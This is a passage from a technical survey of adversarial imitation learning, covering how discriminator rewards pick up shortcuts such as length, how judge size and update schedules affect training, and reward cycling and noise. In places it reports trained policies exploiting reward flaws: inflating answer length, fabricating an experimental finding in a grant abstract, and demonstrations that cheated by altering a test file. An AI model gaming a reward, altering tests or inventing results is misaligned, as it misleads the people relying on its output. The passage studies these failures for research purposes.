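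General-purpose regularisation did not solve the problem. Spectral normalisation, which limits how sharply a network's output can change, helped slightly, but training still failed when the extra blocks were present. The discriminator has to locate the red block to give a useful reward, and the same ability lets it memorise the positions of the others. Żołna and colleagues instead trained the discriminator to ignore differences that could not matter:

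1. Take the first ten frames of each demonstration and each policy episode. The robot has barely moved, so anything that separates these frames is irrelevant to the task.
2. Measure the discriminator's accuracy on them.
3. If it is 50% or higher, reverse the training objective on these frames, so that the update pushes the discriminator to forget whatever it was using.
4. Train as usual on the rest of the data.

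With this change, the policy's best average reward on the task with extra blocks rose to about 180. The policy also succeeded when the gripper in the demonstrations was a different colour. The method still needed data augmentation (random changes to the images' colours, cropping and rotation). Without it, the reward with extra blocks was only about 10. The designer must also find data with no task behaviour, and early frames do not contain cues that appear only later in an episode.

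In another experiment, they replaced the discriminator with an uninformative rule that gave 1 to every demonstration frame and 0 to every policy frame. On the simple lifting task, the policy still reached about half the reward of their full method, probably because its replay memory contained the demonstrations as well as its own experience. With the extra blocks, the policy learned nothing. Some progress on an easy task is therefore weak evidence that the discriminator is informative.

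### Length and punctuation in text

A language model's answer has no obvious equivalent of the early frames, so researchers usually remove unwanted cues from the text before the discriminator receives it. Damani and colleagues compared two inputs for story writing. One discriminator received whole stories, and the other received short descriptions of each story's plot, style and tone, written by a separate language model. The whole-story discriminator relied heavily on length, and the policy's stories swung between longer and shorter during training. This overshooting is expected when the discriminator lags behind the policy. Training with descriptions was more stable and produced stories that received higher scores from the verifier, here a language model that compared each story with a human one.

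Damani and colleagues pass each answer y through a feature map φ and give the discriminator z = φ(y). The density ratio is then taken over z, so two answers with the same z get the same score. For bug fixing, φ removes only the policy's reasoning, and the discriminator still reads the problem, the buggy program and the proposed fix. The reasoning has to be removed because the human fixes came without any, so the discriminator could have identified the policy's answers just by checking whether reasoning was present.

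A summary can also hide faults. If clumsy prose and good prose produce the same description of plot and tone, the discriminator cannot reward the better prose. In the story experiment, the verifier could still catch such faults because it read the full text, but a system with no verifier would lack this protection.

In *Limitation Learning*, a much smaller dialogue study, Kasmanoff and Zalkikar (2025) concluded that the reward depended partly on an even cruder cue, whether a reply contained both words and punctuation. They trained a small recurrent network to answer lines of film dialogue with replies of up to five tokens (words or punctuation marks). Barely coherent replies such as "ok what ?" and "she good ?" were among the highest-scoring, while "? ? ?" was among the lowest. Most random strings of tokens scored badly, but a few earned high rewards. The study reports only a few replies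 and did not try other inputs, so it shows that such a reward can arise but not how common it is.

### Limiting the discriminator to named features

A short list of features makes shortcuts easier to detect, but it doesn't prevent them. In *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026) gave their discriminator eight numbers per answer: scores for helpfulness and harmlessness, the proportions of different topics, and length. The discriminator was a logistic regression on these numbers, their squares and their products, so they could read its coefficients. They trained separate discriminators for answers to adults and answers to children.

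In one experiment, the discriminators were fitted once and then frozen. Both had positive coefficients on length, and the policy's average answer grew from 574 tokens to 1,480, while the demonstrations averaged 532. Ignoring the other features and the products, the coefficients imply that this growth raised the log-odds of an answer being a demonstration by about 2.4 for adults, which multiplies the odds by roughly ten. By the end, the discriminators ranked a random demonstration above a random policy answer less than 8% of the time.

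The table shows how often a language-model judge preferred the trained policy's answers to the original model's. Some runs started from the original model, and others from a copy already trained on the demonstrations with supervised learning.

| Starting point | Length included, frozen | Length included, refitted | Length removed, frozen | Length removed, refitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 67.0% | 72.1% | 83.2% | 84.6% |
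| After supervised training | 58.1% | 85.8% | 83.7% | 84.6% |

When reinforcement learning started from the supervised model, refitting the discriminator as the policy changed stopped answers from growing longer, and they stayed near 648 tokens. Removing length from the discriminator's inputs worked almost as well, even when the discriminator was frozen. When training started from the original model, removing length helped much more than refitting did. Refitting therefore cannot be relied on to correct a poor choice of inputs. The win rates come from a single judge model, which may have its own preferences about length.

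### What the discriminator cannot check

Leaving information out of the discriminator's input can be as harmful as including a shortcut. *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues, 2026) trained a policy to write abstracts for US medical research grants from a title alone. The discriminator, which the paper calls a judge, read the title and the abstract. Biomedical researchers who saw a real and a generated abstract side by side mistook the real one for the generated one 55% of the time.

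The trained policy's abstracts often describe preliminary findings. One reports that a new treatment reduced kidney injury in mice, although the policy had no experimental results to draw on. The judge could not detect that the finding was made up, because real abstracts often contain such claims and it had no results to check them against. Bou and colleagues suggest giving real results to both the policy and the judge. More generally, if an answer has to agree with a source, the discriminator needs that source as input too.

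### Starting from a pretrained model

Most recent discriminators start from a pretrained model, called the backbone, and the backbone's training affects which differences they can detect. In *FAIL*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) compared three backbones while training the image generator FLUX.1 on 13,000 images from a stronger generator. DINOv3 processes only images, so it cannot tell whether a picture matches its prompt. The other two, FLUX.1 itself and the vision-language model Qwen3-VL, also process the prompt.

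The policy was trained in two ways, either by passing the discriminator's gradient back through the image or by using only the discriminator's score, as in ordinary reinforcement learning. The table gives results on UniGen-Bench, which measures how well images follow their prompts, and HPSv3, which estimates human preference. Before training, FLUX.1 scored 51.84 on UniGen-Bench and 8.71 on HPSv3.

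| Backbone | UniGen-Bench, gradient | UniGen-Bench, score only | HPSv3, gradient | HPSv3, score only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 | 60.65 | 64.23 | 10.28 | 11.30 |
| FLUX.1 | 62.70 | 63.33 | 12.35 | 11.40 |
| Qwen3-VL | 62.17 | 64.75 | 10.82 | 11.41 |

When the policy was trained with the discriminator's gradient, the DINOv3 backbone did worst on both HPSv3 and UniGen-Bench. When it was trained on scores only, the backbones performed almost equally on HPSv3, but the gap on UniGen-Bench narrowed only from 2.1 points to 1.4. Ma and colleagues suggest that a policy trained on scores is less able to exploit quirks in the discriminator's internal features because it never receives their gradient.

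It is still surprising that a discriminator with no access to the prompt improved prompt-following by 12 points. This may be partly because each training batch included an expert image for every prompt, which the policy update treated as a perfect attempt. The policy could have learned to follow prompts from those images regardless of what the discriminator detected. The small effect of the backbone may therefore not carry over to systems that train only on the policy's own samples.

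### Larger judges on tasks with hidden answers

Bou and colleagues measured the effect of the judge's size on three tasks whose outputs a program can check, but they did not use the program's verdicts in training. Within each task, they kept the policy and the training settings fixed and varied only the judge's size. All the models came from the Qwen3 family.

The first task was to multiply two four-digit numbers. In the second, Countdown-Code, the policy had to write an arithmetic expression that used three or four given numbers once each and reached a target. In the third, it had to work out a molecule's chemical formula from SMILES, a notation that describes the molecule's structure as a line of text. The policy reasoned in writing before answering, but the judge read only the question and the final answer. The judge output a letter, A for a reference answer or B for a generated one, and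 the reward was the probability it assigned to A. Badly formatted answers earned 0.

The table gives scores on 800 held-out questions, with the size of each model in billions of parameters.

| Task (policy size) | Judge the size of the policy | Larger judge | Trained on the verifier | Supervised copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplication (0.6B) | 0.861 | 0.949 (4B) | 0.938 | 0.005 |
| Countdown-Code (1.7B) | 0.718 | 0.878 (32B) | 0.858 | 0.449 |
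| Chemical formula (8B) | 0.773 | 0.816 (32B) | 0.679 | 0.945 |

The larger judge produced a better policy than the smaller one on every task. On multiplication and Countdown-Code, its lead over the verifier is within the margin of error, so the two are best treated as tied. The Countdown-Code figures are average rewards, and the verifier used in training gives 0.2 to a well-formed wrong answer. If the figures include that partial credit and all answers were well formed, the 32B judge's policy solved about 85% of the puzzles and the 1.7B judge's about 65%.

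On chemical formulas, the judge clearly beat the verifier. Part of the reason may be that a pass-or-fail verifier gives every answer in a GRPO group the same reward when all of them are wrong, whereas a judge can still score some higher than others. Bou and colleagues found that more groups had differences in reward when the judge scored them. This can't be the full explanation, because multiplying the judge's score by the verifier's still gives zero to every answer in an all-wrong group, and that combination reached 0.776. Supervised copying reached 0.945 on this task, so a practitioner would have had no reason to use an adversarial reward.

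### How the judge's score relates to the true error

Bou and colleagues also used the hidden verifiers to check whether the judge gave closer answers higher scores. For multiplication and Countdown-Code, they measured error as the distance from the right number divided by that number, capped at 1. For chemical formulas, they added up the differences in the count of each kind of atom. Answers with smaller errors got higher scores, and on the two arithmetic tasks this relationship was stronger for larger judges. In multiplication, the gap between judges was clearest late in training.

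On multiplication, the judge's accuracy at telling references from policy answers fell towards 50% as the policy improved, but its scores still tracked the remaining errors. This is possible because most policy answers were by then correct and indistinguishable from the references, while the few wrong ones could still receive lower scores. A judge with accuracy near 50% may therefore still be useful.

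Relative error is a rough measure of correctness, however. The product of 1,234 and 5,678 is 7,006,652, so an answer of 7,006,653 is wrong, but its relative error is only about one part in seven million. The correlation therefore mainly shows that the judge detects answers of the wrong size. In Countdown-Code, an expression can also come close to the target while using numbers the problem did not supply. The rise in exact scores is better evidence that the larger judges rewarded correctness.

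These results also weaken the idea that Cai and colleagues did better than Damani and colleagues on Countdown without a verifier because their critic reasoned in writing, since Bou and colleagues' 32B judge matched the verifier without writing any reasoning. The inputs may matter more than they first appeared to. Damani and colleagues' discriminator read both program files in full, while Bou and colleagues' judge read only the expression and a note of whether the policy had altered the test file. The judge was also much larger than the discriminator, and a tenth of Damani and colleagues' demonstrations cheated by altering the test.

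### Size or prior knowledge?

The experiments vary the number of parameters, but a 32B Qwen3 model also starts with more knowledge of arithmetic and chemistry than a 1.7B one. The larger judge may give better rewards because it can already recognise a wrong answer, not because it learns more from the references. Comparing judges of equal size with different pretraining would help to separate these explanations, as would testing how well each judge distinguishes right answers from wrong ones before adversarial training begins.

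The judge's instructions also included some of what the judge was supposed to infer from examples. The multiplication prompt described reference answers as exact products, and the Countdown-Code prompt listed the rules for a valid solution, so a capable model could apply these rules without learning them. The chemistry prompt gave only the question, which makes that task a cleaner test of learning from examples. The gain from a larger judge was smallest on that task.

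Two choices also make the comparison with the verifier more favourable to the judge. Bou and colleagues trained the judge-based runs for longer than the verifier runs, and for each method they reported the best checkpoint on the held-out questions. Somebody without a verifier could not choose a checkpoint this way. The reported margins of error are about what 800 questions would produce on their own, so they don't show how much the results would vary between training runs. Every judge used the same learning rate and the same rule for pausing its updates when it became too accurate, and the smaller judges might have done better with other settings.

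Larger reward models also seem to help outside adversarial training. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained policies to write stories using frozen judges with between 0.6B and 14B parameters. They compared the stories using a 32B model trained on readers' votes. Among judges that gave a verdict without reasoning, larger ones led a 4B policy to write better stories, even when the judge was already bigger than the policy. This study does not separate size from prior knowledge either, and it found that a judge's accuracy on a fixed set of stories did not reliably predict how well it worked as a reward.

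A smaller discriminator sometimes works better, though. In Żołna and colleagues' block-lifting task, a tiny discriminator on top of a fixed network with random weights handled the extra blocks better than a fully trainable one, probably because it could less easily memorise their positions. That task had 100 demonstrations and images full of irrelevant detail. Bou and colleagues had between 15,000 and 20,000 reference answers per task, each reduced to a number, an expression or a formula, which left few shortcuts to find. It therefore makes sense to remove irrelevant cues and check the scores of held-out demonstrations before trying a larger discriminator. If the held-out scores are sound but the policy stops improving, a larger or more knowledgeable discriminator is worth trying. It adds computation only during training, because the finished policy runs without it.

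## Training the discriminator and the policy together without reward collapse

A discriminator with well-chosen inputs can still give a useless reward if it trains at the wrong pace. If it learns much faster than the policy, it recognises every policy sample and gives them all nearly the same score. If it learns too slowly, the policy can exploit its mistakes. Even when neither network is too strong, the two can oscillate as each adapts to the other. Published training recipes are meant to prevent all three problems, but they differ on whether the discriminator should train more or less often than the policy.

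### When the discriminator wins

In *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks* (2017), Arjovsky and Bottou explained how a discriminator can become perfect. An image generator that starts from a short list of random numbers can produce only a thin slice of all possible images, and real images probably occupy another thin slice. Two such slices almost never line up in a space with thousands of dimensions. A smooth discriminator can then output 1 on real images and 0 on generated ones, with a slope of zero at almost every point of both slices. A generator that follows the discriminator's gradient therefore gets no information about how to improve. They also proved that, under the original objective, the generator's gradient shrinks towards zero as the discriminator approaches perfection.

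The theorem does not strictly apply to a language model, because the model gives every string some probability. In practice the outcome is similar, because long answers from the policy almost never match reference answers, and a large discriminator can learn to distinguish the two.

Reinforcement learning trains the policy on the discriminator's scores and doesn't use its slope, so the discriminator can be flat around each answer and still be useful if better answers get higher scores. A perfect discriminator removes the differences between scores too, since it gives every policy sample a 0. But a real network only gets close to 0, and the effect of the small differences that remain depends on the reward mapping and on whether GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation.

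Suppose three answers to the same prompt have D values of 0.001, 0.002 and 0.003. The table shows their advantages.

| D | Reward D | Reward log D | Reward D, divided | Reward log D, divided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | −0.001 | −0.60 | −1.22 | −1.32 |
| 0.002 | 0 | +0.10 | 0 | +0.21 |
| 0.003 | +0.001 | +0.50 | +1.22 | +1.11 |

The rewards for the best and worst answers differ by only 0.002 when the reward is D, but by 1.1 when it is log D, which is as much as log D differs between answers with D values of 0.25 and 0.75. Dividing the advantages by their standard deviation puts both sets on the same scale, and the choice between D and log D then makes little difference.

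The division helps only if the differences in D reflect how close the answers are to the demonstrations. The third answer may be closer than the first. But a policy sample with D = 0.002 affects the discriminator's weights only 0.4% as strongly as one with D = 0.5, so training does little to correct the order of these three answers. If the order is random, the division produces a full-sized update in a random direction. Without the division, plain D gives a tiny update and the policy nearly stops learning from the discriminator.

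Damani and colleagues used plain D without the division, while Bou and colleagues used plain D with it. A saturated discriminator would therefore be more likely to stall the first policy and to move the second in random directions. Optimisers such as Adam reduce this contrast, because they rescale each step by the recent size of the gradients and can restore some of the lost step size. But they can't restore the balance between the reward and other terms in the objective. For story writing, Damani and colleagues added a KL penalty, which penalises the policy for moving away from a reference model, with a coefficient of 0.001. If the rewards in a group differ by only 0.002, the penalty for a KL divergence of 2 is as large as the difference in reward between the best and worst answers.

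The discriminator's accuracy alone is not enough to detect saturation. If the policy's answers have D values of 0.1, 0.25 and 0.4, the discriminator classifies all of them correctly, but their rewards differ by up to 0.3. It is better to also record the average D and the spread of rewards within each group before any rescaling.

### Why the two networks can go round in circles

Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin studied a very small adversarial game in *Which Training Methods for GANs Do Actually Converge?*, published in 2018. A simplified version has one number for each network:

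L = ψθ

Let θ be how much longer the policy's answers are than the demonstrations, and let ψ be how heavily the discriminator marks down length. The discriminator changes ψ to increase L, and the policy changes θ to reduce it. The equilibrium is at θ = ψ = 0, where the lengths match and the discriminator ignores length. If both update at once with step size h, then

θ_new = θ − hψ and ψ_new = ψ + hθ

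Squaring and adding these gives

θ_new² + ψ_new² = (1 + h²)(θ² + ψ²)

Every step therefore moves the pair farther from equilibrium. With h = 0.1, the distance grows by a factor of √1.01 per step, or about 1.64 over 100 steps.

To see why, suppose θ starts at 1 and ψ at 0. The discriminator begins to penalize longer answers, so the policy shortens them. By the time the lengths match, ψ is near its largest value, so the policy keeps shortening its answers until they are too short. The discriminator then starts to reward longer ones, and the cycle repeats about every 63 steps. If the networks are updated in turn, as in Ho and Ermon's algorithm, the circles stop growing but don't shrink.

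Now subtract a penalty of ψ²/2 from the discriminator's objective. Its update becomes

ψ_new = ψ + h(θ − ψ)

With simultaneous updates and the same step size, the distance now shrinks to about √0.91 times its previous value at each step, so after 100 steps it is about 1% of its starting value. The penalty reduces the discriminator's preference toward zero as the difference in length disappears, so the policy overshoots less.

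The game cycles even though it has no sampling noise, no limit on what either network can represent and no misleading inputs. Cycling in a real run therefore doesn't prove that any of these problems is the cause, although each could make it worse.

### A penalty that pulls D towards one half

In *C-GAIL*, Luo, Pearce and colleagues (2024) analysed Ho and Ermon's full method using control theory, which studies how to steer a changing system to a chosen state and keep it there. They described training with two differential equations, one for the discriminator and one for the policy. The desired state is a policy identical to the expert's, with D = 0.5 everywhere. Training can settle in that state only if both equations give zero change there.

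When the policy matches the expert and D is 0.5 everywhere, the discriminator stops changing but the policy does not. Ho and Ermon's objective includes an entropy bonus, which rewards randomness in the policy's actions. Since the discriminator rewards all behaviour equally at this point, only the bonus distinguishes one action from another, and the policy would drift away from the expert.

This result explains only part of the method's instability. Ho and Ermon rarely used the bonus, and Luo and colleagues show that without it the desired state is an equilibrium. But an equilibrium does not guarantee convergence. The two-parameter game has one, and training never reaches it without the penalty.

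Luo and colleagues next designed a correction for each equation and proved that the corrected system converges if it starts close enough to the desired state. The proof covers only a simplified problem with one step of behaviour. It also treats the probability of each action as a separate number, without requiring the probabilities to add up to 1. The policy's correction depends on the expert's action probabilities, which are unknown in practice. Their algorithm, C-GAIL, therefore keeps only the discriminator's correction, which subtracts a penalty from its objective for every sample:

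(k/2)(D − ½)²

No convergence proof covers this version. Like the penalty on ψ, it pulls the discriminator back towards giving every input the same score.

The penalty doesn't necessarily prevent saturation. For behaviour that never appears in the demonstrations, the discriminator maximises log(1 − D) − (k/2)(D − ½)². The maximum stays at D = 0 for any k up to 2. At k = 10 it moves to D = 0.35, but all behaviour missing from the demonstrations gets that score, so the reward still doesn't distinguish between better and worse examples of it. Luo and colleagues tried k = 0.1, 1 and 10 with the original method and generally found faster and steadier training with all three. This suggests the benefit comes mostly from damping the cycles.

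They also added the penalty to Kostrikov and colleagues' Discriminator-Actor-Critic (DAC) and trained it on five simulated robots with four demonstrations each. The table shows how many updates, in millions, each version needed to reach 95% of its best return, and the final return with its standard deviation.

| Robot | Updates, DAC | Updates, with penalty | Return, DAC | Return, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
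| HalfCheetah | 0.13 | 0.08 | 5,098 ± 63 | 5,102 ± 6 |
| Hopper | 0.51 | 0.06 | 3,521 ± 37 | 3,586 ± 9 |
| Reacher | 0.02 | 0.01 | −10.6 ± 5.6 | −8.6 ± 1.5 |
| Ant | 0.92 | 0.34 | 3,268 ± 1,301 | 4,239 ± 43 |
| Walker2d | 0.43 | 0.41 | 4,559 ± 303 | 5,913 ± 147 |

Reliability improved most consistently, since the standard deviation fell on every robot. By the end of training, the penalised policies also visited states less than half as far from the expert's, measured by Wasserstein distance.

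Results on five Atari games were more mixed. On Q*bert, the average score over ten runs rose from −7 to 429, compared with the expert's 599, and on Hero it rose from 13,943 to 23,913. On Seaquest it fell slightly. On Pong it stayed close to 0 with or without the penalty, while the expert scored 21.

The penalty can also lower a score that was above the expert's. Luo and colleagues added it to DiffAIL, an adversarial method that uses a diffusion model in its discriminator. On Ant, where the expert scored 4,228, DiffAIL scored 5,143 without the penalty and 4,207 with it. This drop is good if the aim is to match the expert but bad if the aim is the highest score.

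### Controlling the discriminator's pace

Most recent recipes control when the discriminator trains and which samples it sees, but leave its objective unchanged. In *Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction*, Wu, Brade and colleagues (2025) trained a model to play chords under a live melody, adding a discriminator's reward to fixed rewards for harmony. In *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025) trained language models on worked solutions to mathematical, medical and general academic questions.

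| Work | Start of training | Later discriminator updates | Reward from the discriminator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damani and colleagues | 20 steps with the policy fixed | Only when accuracy is below 0.8 | D |
| Bou and colleagues, grant abstracts | Updates without a gate | Skipped when average accuracy is above 0.75, at most 50 times in a row | D, from averaged weights |
| Wu and colleagues | 200 steps with one discriminator update per five policy updates | Only when the policy's average reward from the discriminator is above 1.0 | −log(1 − D) |
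| Fanconi and colleagues | 250 steps with the policy fixed | Three per policy update | Log-ratio, clipped |

A discriminator built from a language model starts with an untrained output layer, so its first scores are close to random. A warm-up period, in which only the discriminator trains, avoids passing this noise to the policy. But the untrained policy's outputs are the easiest to recognise, so a long warm-up could saturate the reward before the policy's first update. The spread of scores at the end of the warm-up shows whether this has happened.

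An **update gate** pauses the discriminator's training when its accuracy passes a threshold, to keep it from getting too far ahead of the policy. The same threshold can have different effects on different tasks. In the earlier example with behaviours A and B, the best possible discriminator against the untrained policy labels every A a demonstration and every B a policy sample, and it is right 70% of the time. A gate set at 80% would never pause it. On long answers, where a discriminator might reach 99%, the same gate would pause it early.

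Damani and colleagues also made the discriminator's task harder by training it only on policy answers that passed the verifier. The discriminator therefore couldn't raise its accuracy by spotting obviously broken answers, which get zero reward anyway.

Wu and colleagues update the discriminator only when the average reward, −log(1 − D) over the policy's samples, exceeds 1.0. Against an ideal discriminator, this average cannot exceed log 2, or about 0.693, so the discriminator stays fixed until the policy has learned to fool it. This gives the policy a fixed target and time to catch up, but also time to exploit the discriminator's errors. Separate rewards for harmony limit this risk in their system, but a system whose only reward comes from the discriminator would lack that protection.

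They also used label smoothing, which in its usual form, with their setting of 0.1, changes the training targets from 1 and 0 to 0.95 and 0.05. An ideal discriminator then never outputs less than 0.05. This limits its confidence but doesn't restore lost differences between scores. Scores of 0.001 and 0.003 would become 0.0509 and 0.0527, and the difference between their logarithms would fall from 1.1 to 0.035.

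If the discriminator trains only on recent samples, it can stop recognising old tricks, and the policy can return to them. Damani and colleagues kept two replay buffers of past policy answers, one with the most recent and one with a roughly uniform sample from the whole run. Each discriminator batch drew its policy answers equally from the two buffers.

With replay, the discriminator compares the demonstrations with a mixture of past and present policies. Suppose the policy in the A and B example has reached the correct 90% share of A, but half of the discriminator's policy samples date from when the share was 50%. A's share of the mixture is then 70%. The ideal scores are 0.9/(0.9 + 0.7) = 0.56 for A and 0.1/(0.1 + 0.3) = 0.25 for B, so the reward still pushes the policy towards A. This bias does little harm if the old samples are bad answers, but it matters more when the policy has to match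 a mixture of acceptable styles. A short replay window reduces the bias.

**Averaged weights.** In their grant-abstract run, Bou and colleagues kept two copies of the judge. The first trained as usual, while the second supplied the rewards. At each update, the second copy's weights moved 0.5% of the way towards the first's. The reward therefore reflected roughly the last 200 updates, and a single unusual batch could hardly change it. If the gate had skipped some updates, the next one made up for them by moving the weights further. After 50 skipped updates, the weights could move about 22% of the way at once, so the reward could still jump after a long pause.

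Averaging reduces noise but delays the policy's response to each change. In the two-parameter game without a penalty, this delay makes a policy that follows a running average of ψ spiral outwards, even if the networks take turns updating. With the penalty, training can still converge. Averaging is therefore better suited to rewards that jump between updates than to rewards that cycle slowly and regularly.

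Fanconi and colleagues clipped the log-ratio reward to a fixed range so that extreme values could not dominate an update. They compared six settings on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, using a 3-billion-parameter model. Accuracy was between 52% and 58% and did not rise or fall steadily as the range widened. The run without clipping reached 58%. They concluded that clipping matters little once the other stabilising measures are in place.

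A saturated discriminator would make clipping more dangerous. D values of 0.001 and 0.003 correspond to log-ratios of −6.9 and −5.8, but a lower limit of −5 raises both to −5 and removes the difference between them.

### Should the discriminator train more or less?

Fanconi et al. argue that with only one discriminator update per policy update, the discriminator falls behind the policy, so its rewards become noisy and the policy can exploit them. They updated the discriminator three times per policy update, at twice the policy's learning rate. Damani et al., Bou et al. and Wu et al. instead held the discriminator back.

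The two-parameter game suggests how both could be right: extra discriminator training helps when something restrains the discriminator's confidence. When the discriminator takes three steps for each policy step, with the policy moving last, the pair still circles forever without the penalty. With the penalty, 100 policy steps reduce the distance from equilibrium to less than a millionth of its starting value, compared with about 0.5% when the discriminator takes one step per policy step. The penalty makes the discriminator's best choice ψ = θ, which shrinks as the policy improves, whereas without it any difference in length makes it worthwhile to increase ψ without limit.

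In Fanconi and colleagues' system, the training labels provide some of that restraint. A policy solution counts as a positive example if its final answer matches the expert's, and expert solutions with deliberately inserted errors count as negative examples. Both classes therefore contain text from both sources, so the discriminator can't become perfect just by recognising the policy's style.

In a test on GSM8K with another 3-billion-parameter model, labels from the answer-matching rule raised accuracy from 31% to 56% and the correlation between the reward and correctness from 0.18 to 0.47. But on a maths problem, comparing the final answer with the expert's is close to checking it with a verifier, so the discriminator learned partly from correctness labels, which an ordinary adversarial discriminator doesn't have.

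Frequent updates also failed to stabilise every version. Fanconi and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on GSM8K with three kinds of reward. It reached 85.8% when the discriminator judged only the end of each solution, 78.8% when it gave a score every 15 tokens, and 38.4% when it scored every token. Supervised training reached 70.1%. They attribute the 38.4% result to the larger number of token-level misclassifications that reach the policy.

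None of this directly tests the effect of the number of updates. Fanconi et al. report no matching run with one discriminator update, and neither Damani et al. nor Bou et al. report a run without their gate. The settings in these recipes are reasonable starting points, but there is little evidence that they are the best.

Looking at the discriminator's behaviour is therefore more useful than copying a ratio. If the discriminator can't separate new policy answers from held-out demonstrations but people or another model easily can, it probably needs more training or capacity. If nearly all the policy's scores are close to 0 and their order changes from one discriminator checkpoint to the next, more updates of the same kind are unlikely to help. A gate, a penalty or harder training examples would be a better choice.

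### Cycles in the grant-abstract run

Bou and colleagues' experiment with grant abstracts shows that a run can cycle and still make progress. They trained a 32-billion-parameter policy with a 235-billion-parameter judge and combined the gate, replay and averaged weights. The judge's accuracy on new abstracts repeatedly fell and recovered, while its accuracy on replayed abstracts stayed high.

They suggest that the policy found new features that fooled the judge until the judge learned to recognise them. If so, each cycle leaves fewer differences for the judge to find. The high accuracy on replayed abstracts supports part of this account, since it suggests that the policy was not succeeding by returning to tricks the judge had forgotten. However, the judge had probably already trained on many of those abstracts, so old policy answers that had never been used for training would give a stronger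 test.

The judge could also have recovered in some cases by memorising the real abstracts. Each training step used 64 grant titles from a set of about 20,000, so each title came up about once every 312 steps. Each time, the judge's batch could include 16 copies of the real abstract, one for each policy answer. Memorising these abstracts would make the judge more accurate without teaching it anything new about the policy's writing. Testing the judge on unseen real abstracts would show whether this had happened.

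The best evidence of progress comes from models that took no part in training. Bou and colleagues showed five language models a real and a generated abstract and asked them to pick out the generated one. The starting policy fooled them in at most 4% of comparisons, and the final checkpoint fooled them in about 35%, though the rate dropped and recovered several times in between. If the training judge's accuracy had risen and fallen in the same way while the outside models' results stayed flat, the policy could have been repeating earlier changes without improving.

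Replay and averaging did not remove the cycles. An earlier run on biomedical paper abstracts used neither technique and showed a similar sawtooth pattern in reward and judge accuracy. The tasks and model sizes differed, so the two runs don't show whether the techniques made the cycles smaller.

Cycling also makes it risky to choose a checkpoint by its training reward. The reward is highest when the policy has just begun to exploit a weakness that the judge's training has not yet corrected, so the highest-reward checkpoint may be a poor choice. Rewards from different steps also come from different versions of the judge, so they are not directly comparable. It is safer to save checkpoints throughout the run and compare them all using the same outside judge or human raters.

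## Testing whether the reward is smooth or noisy

A discriminator can train at a sensible pace, give the policy's samples clearly different scores and still push the policy in the wrong direction. The reward may differ sharply between nearly identical behaviours. It may be arbitrary for behaviour that appears in neither the demonstrations nor the policy's samples. Or it may change for the same behaviour from one discriminator update to the next. All three problems are often called noise, but they need different tests and remedies.

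### How each kind of noise misleads the policy

Because a policy gradient works from scores, what matters is how the reward varies over the range of behaviour that the policy samples. Suppose a policy sets a joint angle to μ + σz, where z is a standard normal random number. The gradient with respect to μ is

average of r(μ + σz) · z / σ

which moves μ towards angles that score well. Now let the reward rise by 0.05 for each σ, and add jagged bumps, much narrower than σ, with a standard deviation of 0.2. The bumps cancel out on average but not in a small batch. With 16 samples, they cause an error as large as the true slope, and it takes 144 samples to reduce that error to a third. A jagged reward therefore slows learning but doesn't prevent it, as long as the policy explores widely. Once σ shrinks to the width of a bump, the policy climbs the nearest one.

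More samples don't help when the reward is arbitrary. For behaviour missing from both sets of data, the formula for the ideal discriminator gives 0/0, so the training objective doesn't constrain the output. Diwan and colleagues point out that the discriminator learns to separate the demonstrations from the current policy's behaviour, not from everything else. The policy can enter unfamiliar territory whenever it explores or updates. If the reward there is too high, the whole batch pushes the policy further in, and if it is too low, the policy moves away from what may have been an improvement. The next discriminator update can correct the reward, but only after the policy has been trained on it.

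The effect is easiest to see at the start of training. Orsini and colleagues started training from policies that had already learned to copy the demonstrations. These policies usually got worse quickly because the networks guiding their updates still had random weights, and starting this way helped very little overall.

Overfitting can also make rewards arbitrary. Wang, Ciliberto and colleagues built a toy task in *Random Expert Distillation* (2019) in which the state is a number between −1 and 1 and the correct action is its sign. A discriminator with too many parameters gradually memorised the demonstrations and gave arbitrary rewards in part of the range. The policy still learned the task, with as few as five demonstrations, but more slowly than with a fixed reward. A flawed reward can still work in this task because there are only two actions, with no later consequences, and the reward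 only has to rank the correct one higher.

Changes in the reward over time are harder to judge because some are necessary. In the earlier example with behaviours A and B, B's reward had to rise when the policy chose A too often. A change in reward is a fault when it does not correspond to any change in the policy. If a behaviour scores above average in one round and below average in the next, the two updates cancel out or the policy swings back and forth.

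Wang, Ciliberto and colleagues saw something similar in a driving simulator with one human demonstration. A policy trained with Ho and Ermon's method often lost the ability to avoid an obstacle after the discriminator's next update. It drove an average distance of 795 before a collision. The policy it started from, trained only to copy the demonstration, averaged 1,033, and the human drove 7,485. A policy trained with a fixed reward averaged 4,825, although it was also penalized for ending an episode in an unfamiliar state.

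In systems that learn from stored experience, the stored rewards also go out of date. Blondé, Strasser and Kalousis (2020), in *Lipschitzness is all you need to tame off-policy generative adversarial imitation learning*, recalculated each stored reward with the latest discriminator whenever they reused it. They also tried two standard methods that rescale returns using running statistics. Neither method helped, and both clearly hurt performance on some tasks, probably because the statistics still reflected old rewards.

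### The maze pictures

Diwan and colleagues plotted the reward in a simple maze task. The agent starts near the top of an L-shaped maze and has to reach a goal at the bottom right. The demonstrations follow the corridor instead of heading straight for the goal. At several points in training, the researchers took one fixed position and coloured every position the agent could reach next by its reward.

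In the discriminator's plots, reward changes abruptly between neighbouring positions, and the pattern differs from one point in training to another. The plots for the paper's own method, which scores closeness to the demonstrations with a pretrained network, show a smooth surface that stays the same because the network is frozen. It is unclear how much of the discriminator's change over training is a fault, because the policy was improving between plots. Distinguishing a fault from a normal response to the changing policy requires holding the policy fixed.

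### Pausing the policy

Diwan and colleagues ran this test on a simulated humanoid learning to walk with Adversarial Motion Priors (AMP). They trained normally for 2, 5 or 10 million samples, then stopped updating the policy but kept training the discriminator. They plotted the rewards for several independent runs of the fixed policy. The rewards varied widely, but less when the policy had trained for longer before the pause. All three pauses came in the first sixth of a normal run of 60 million samples, so the test gives little evidence about the later stages.

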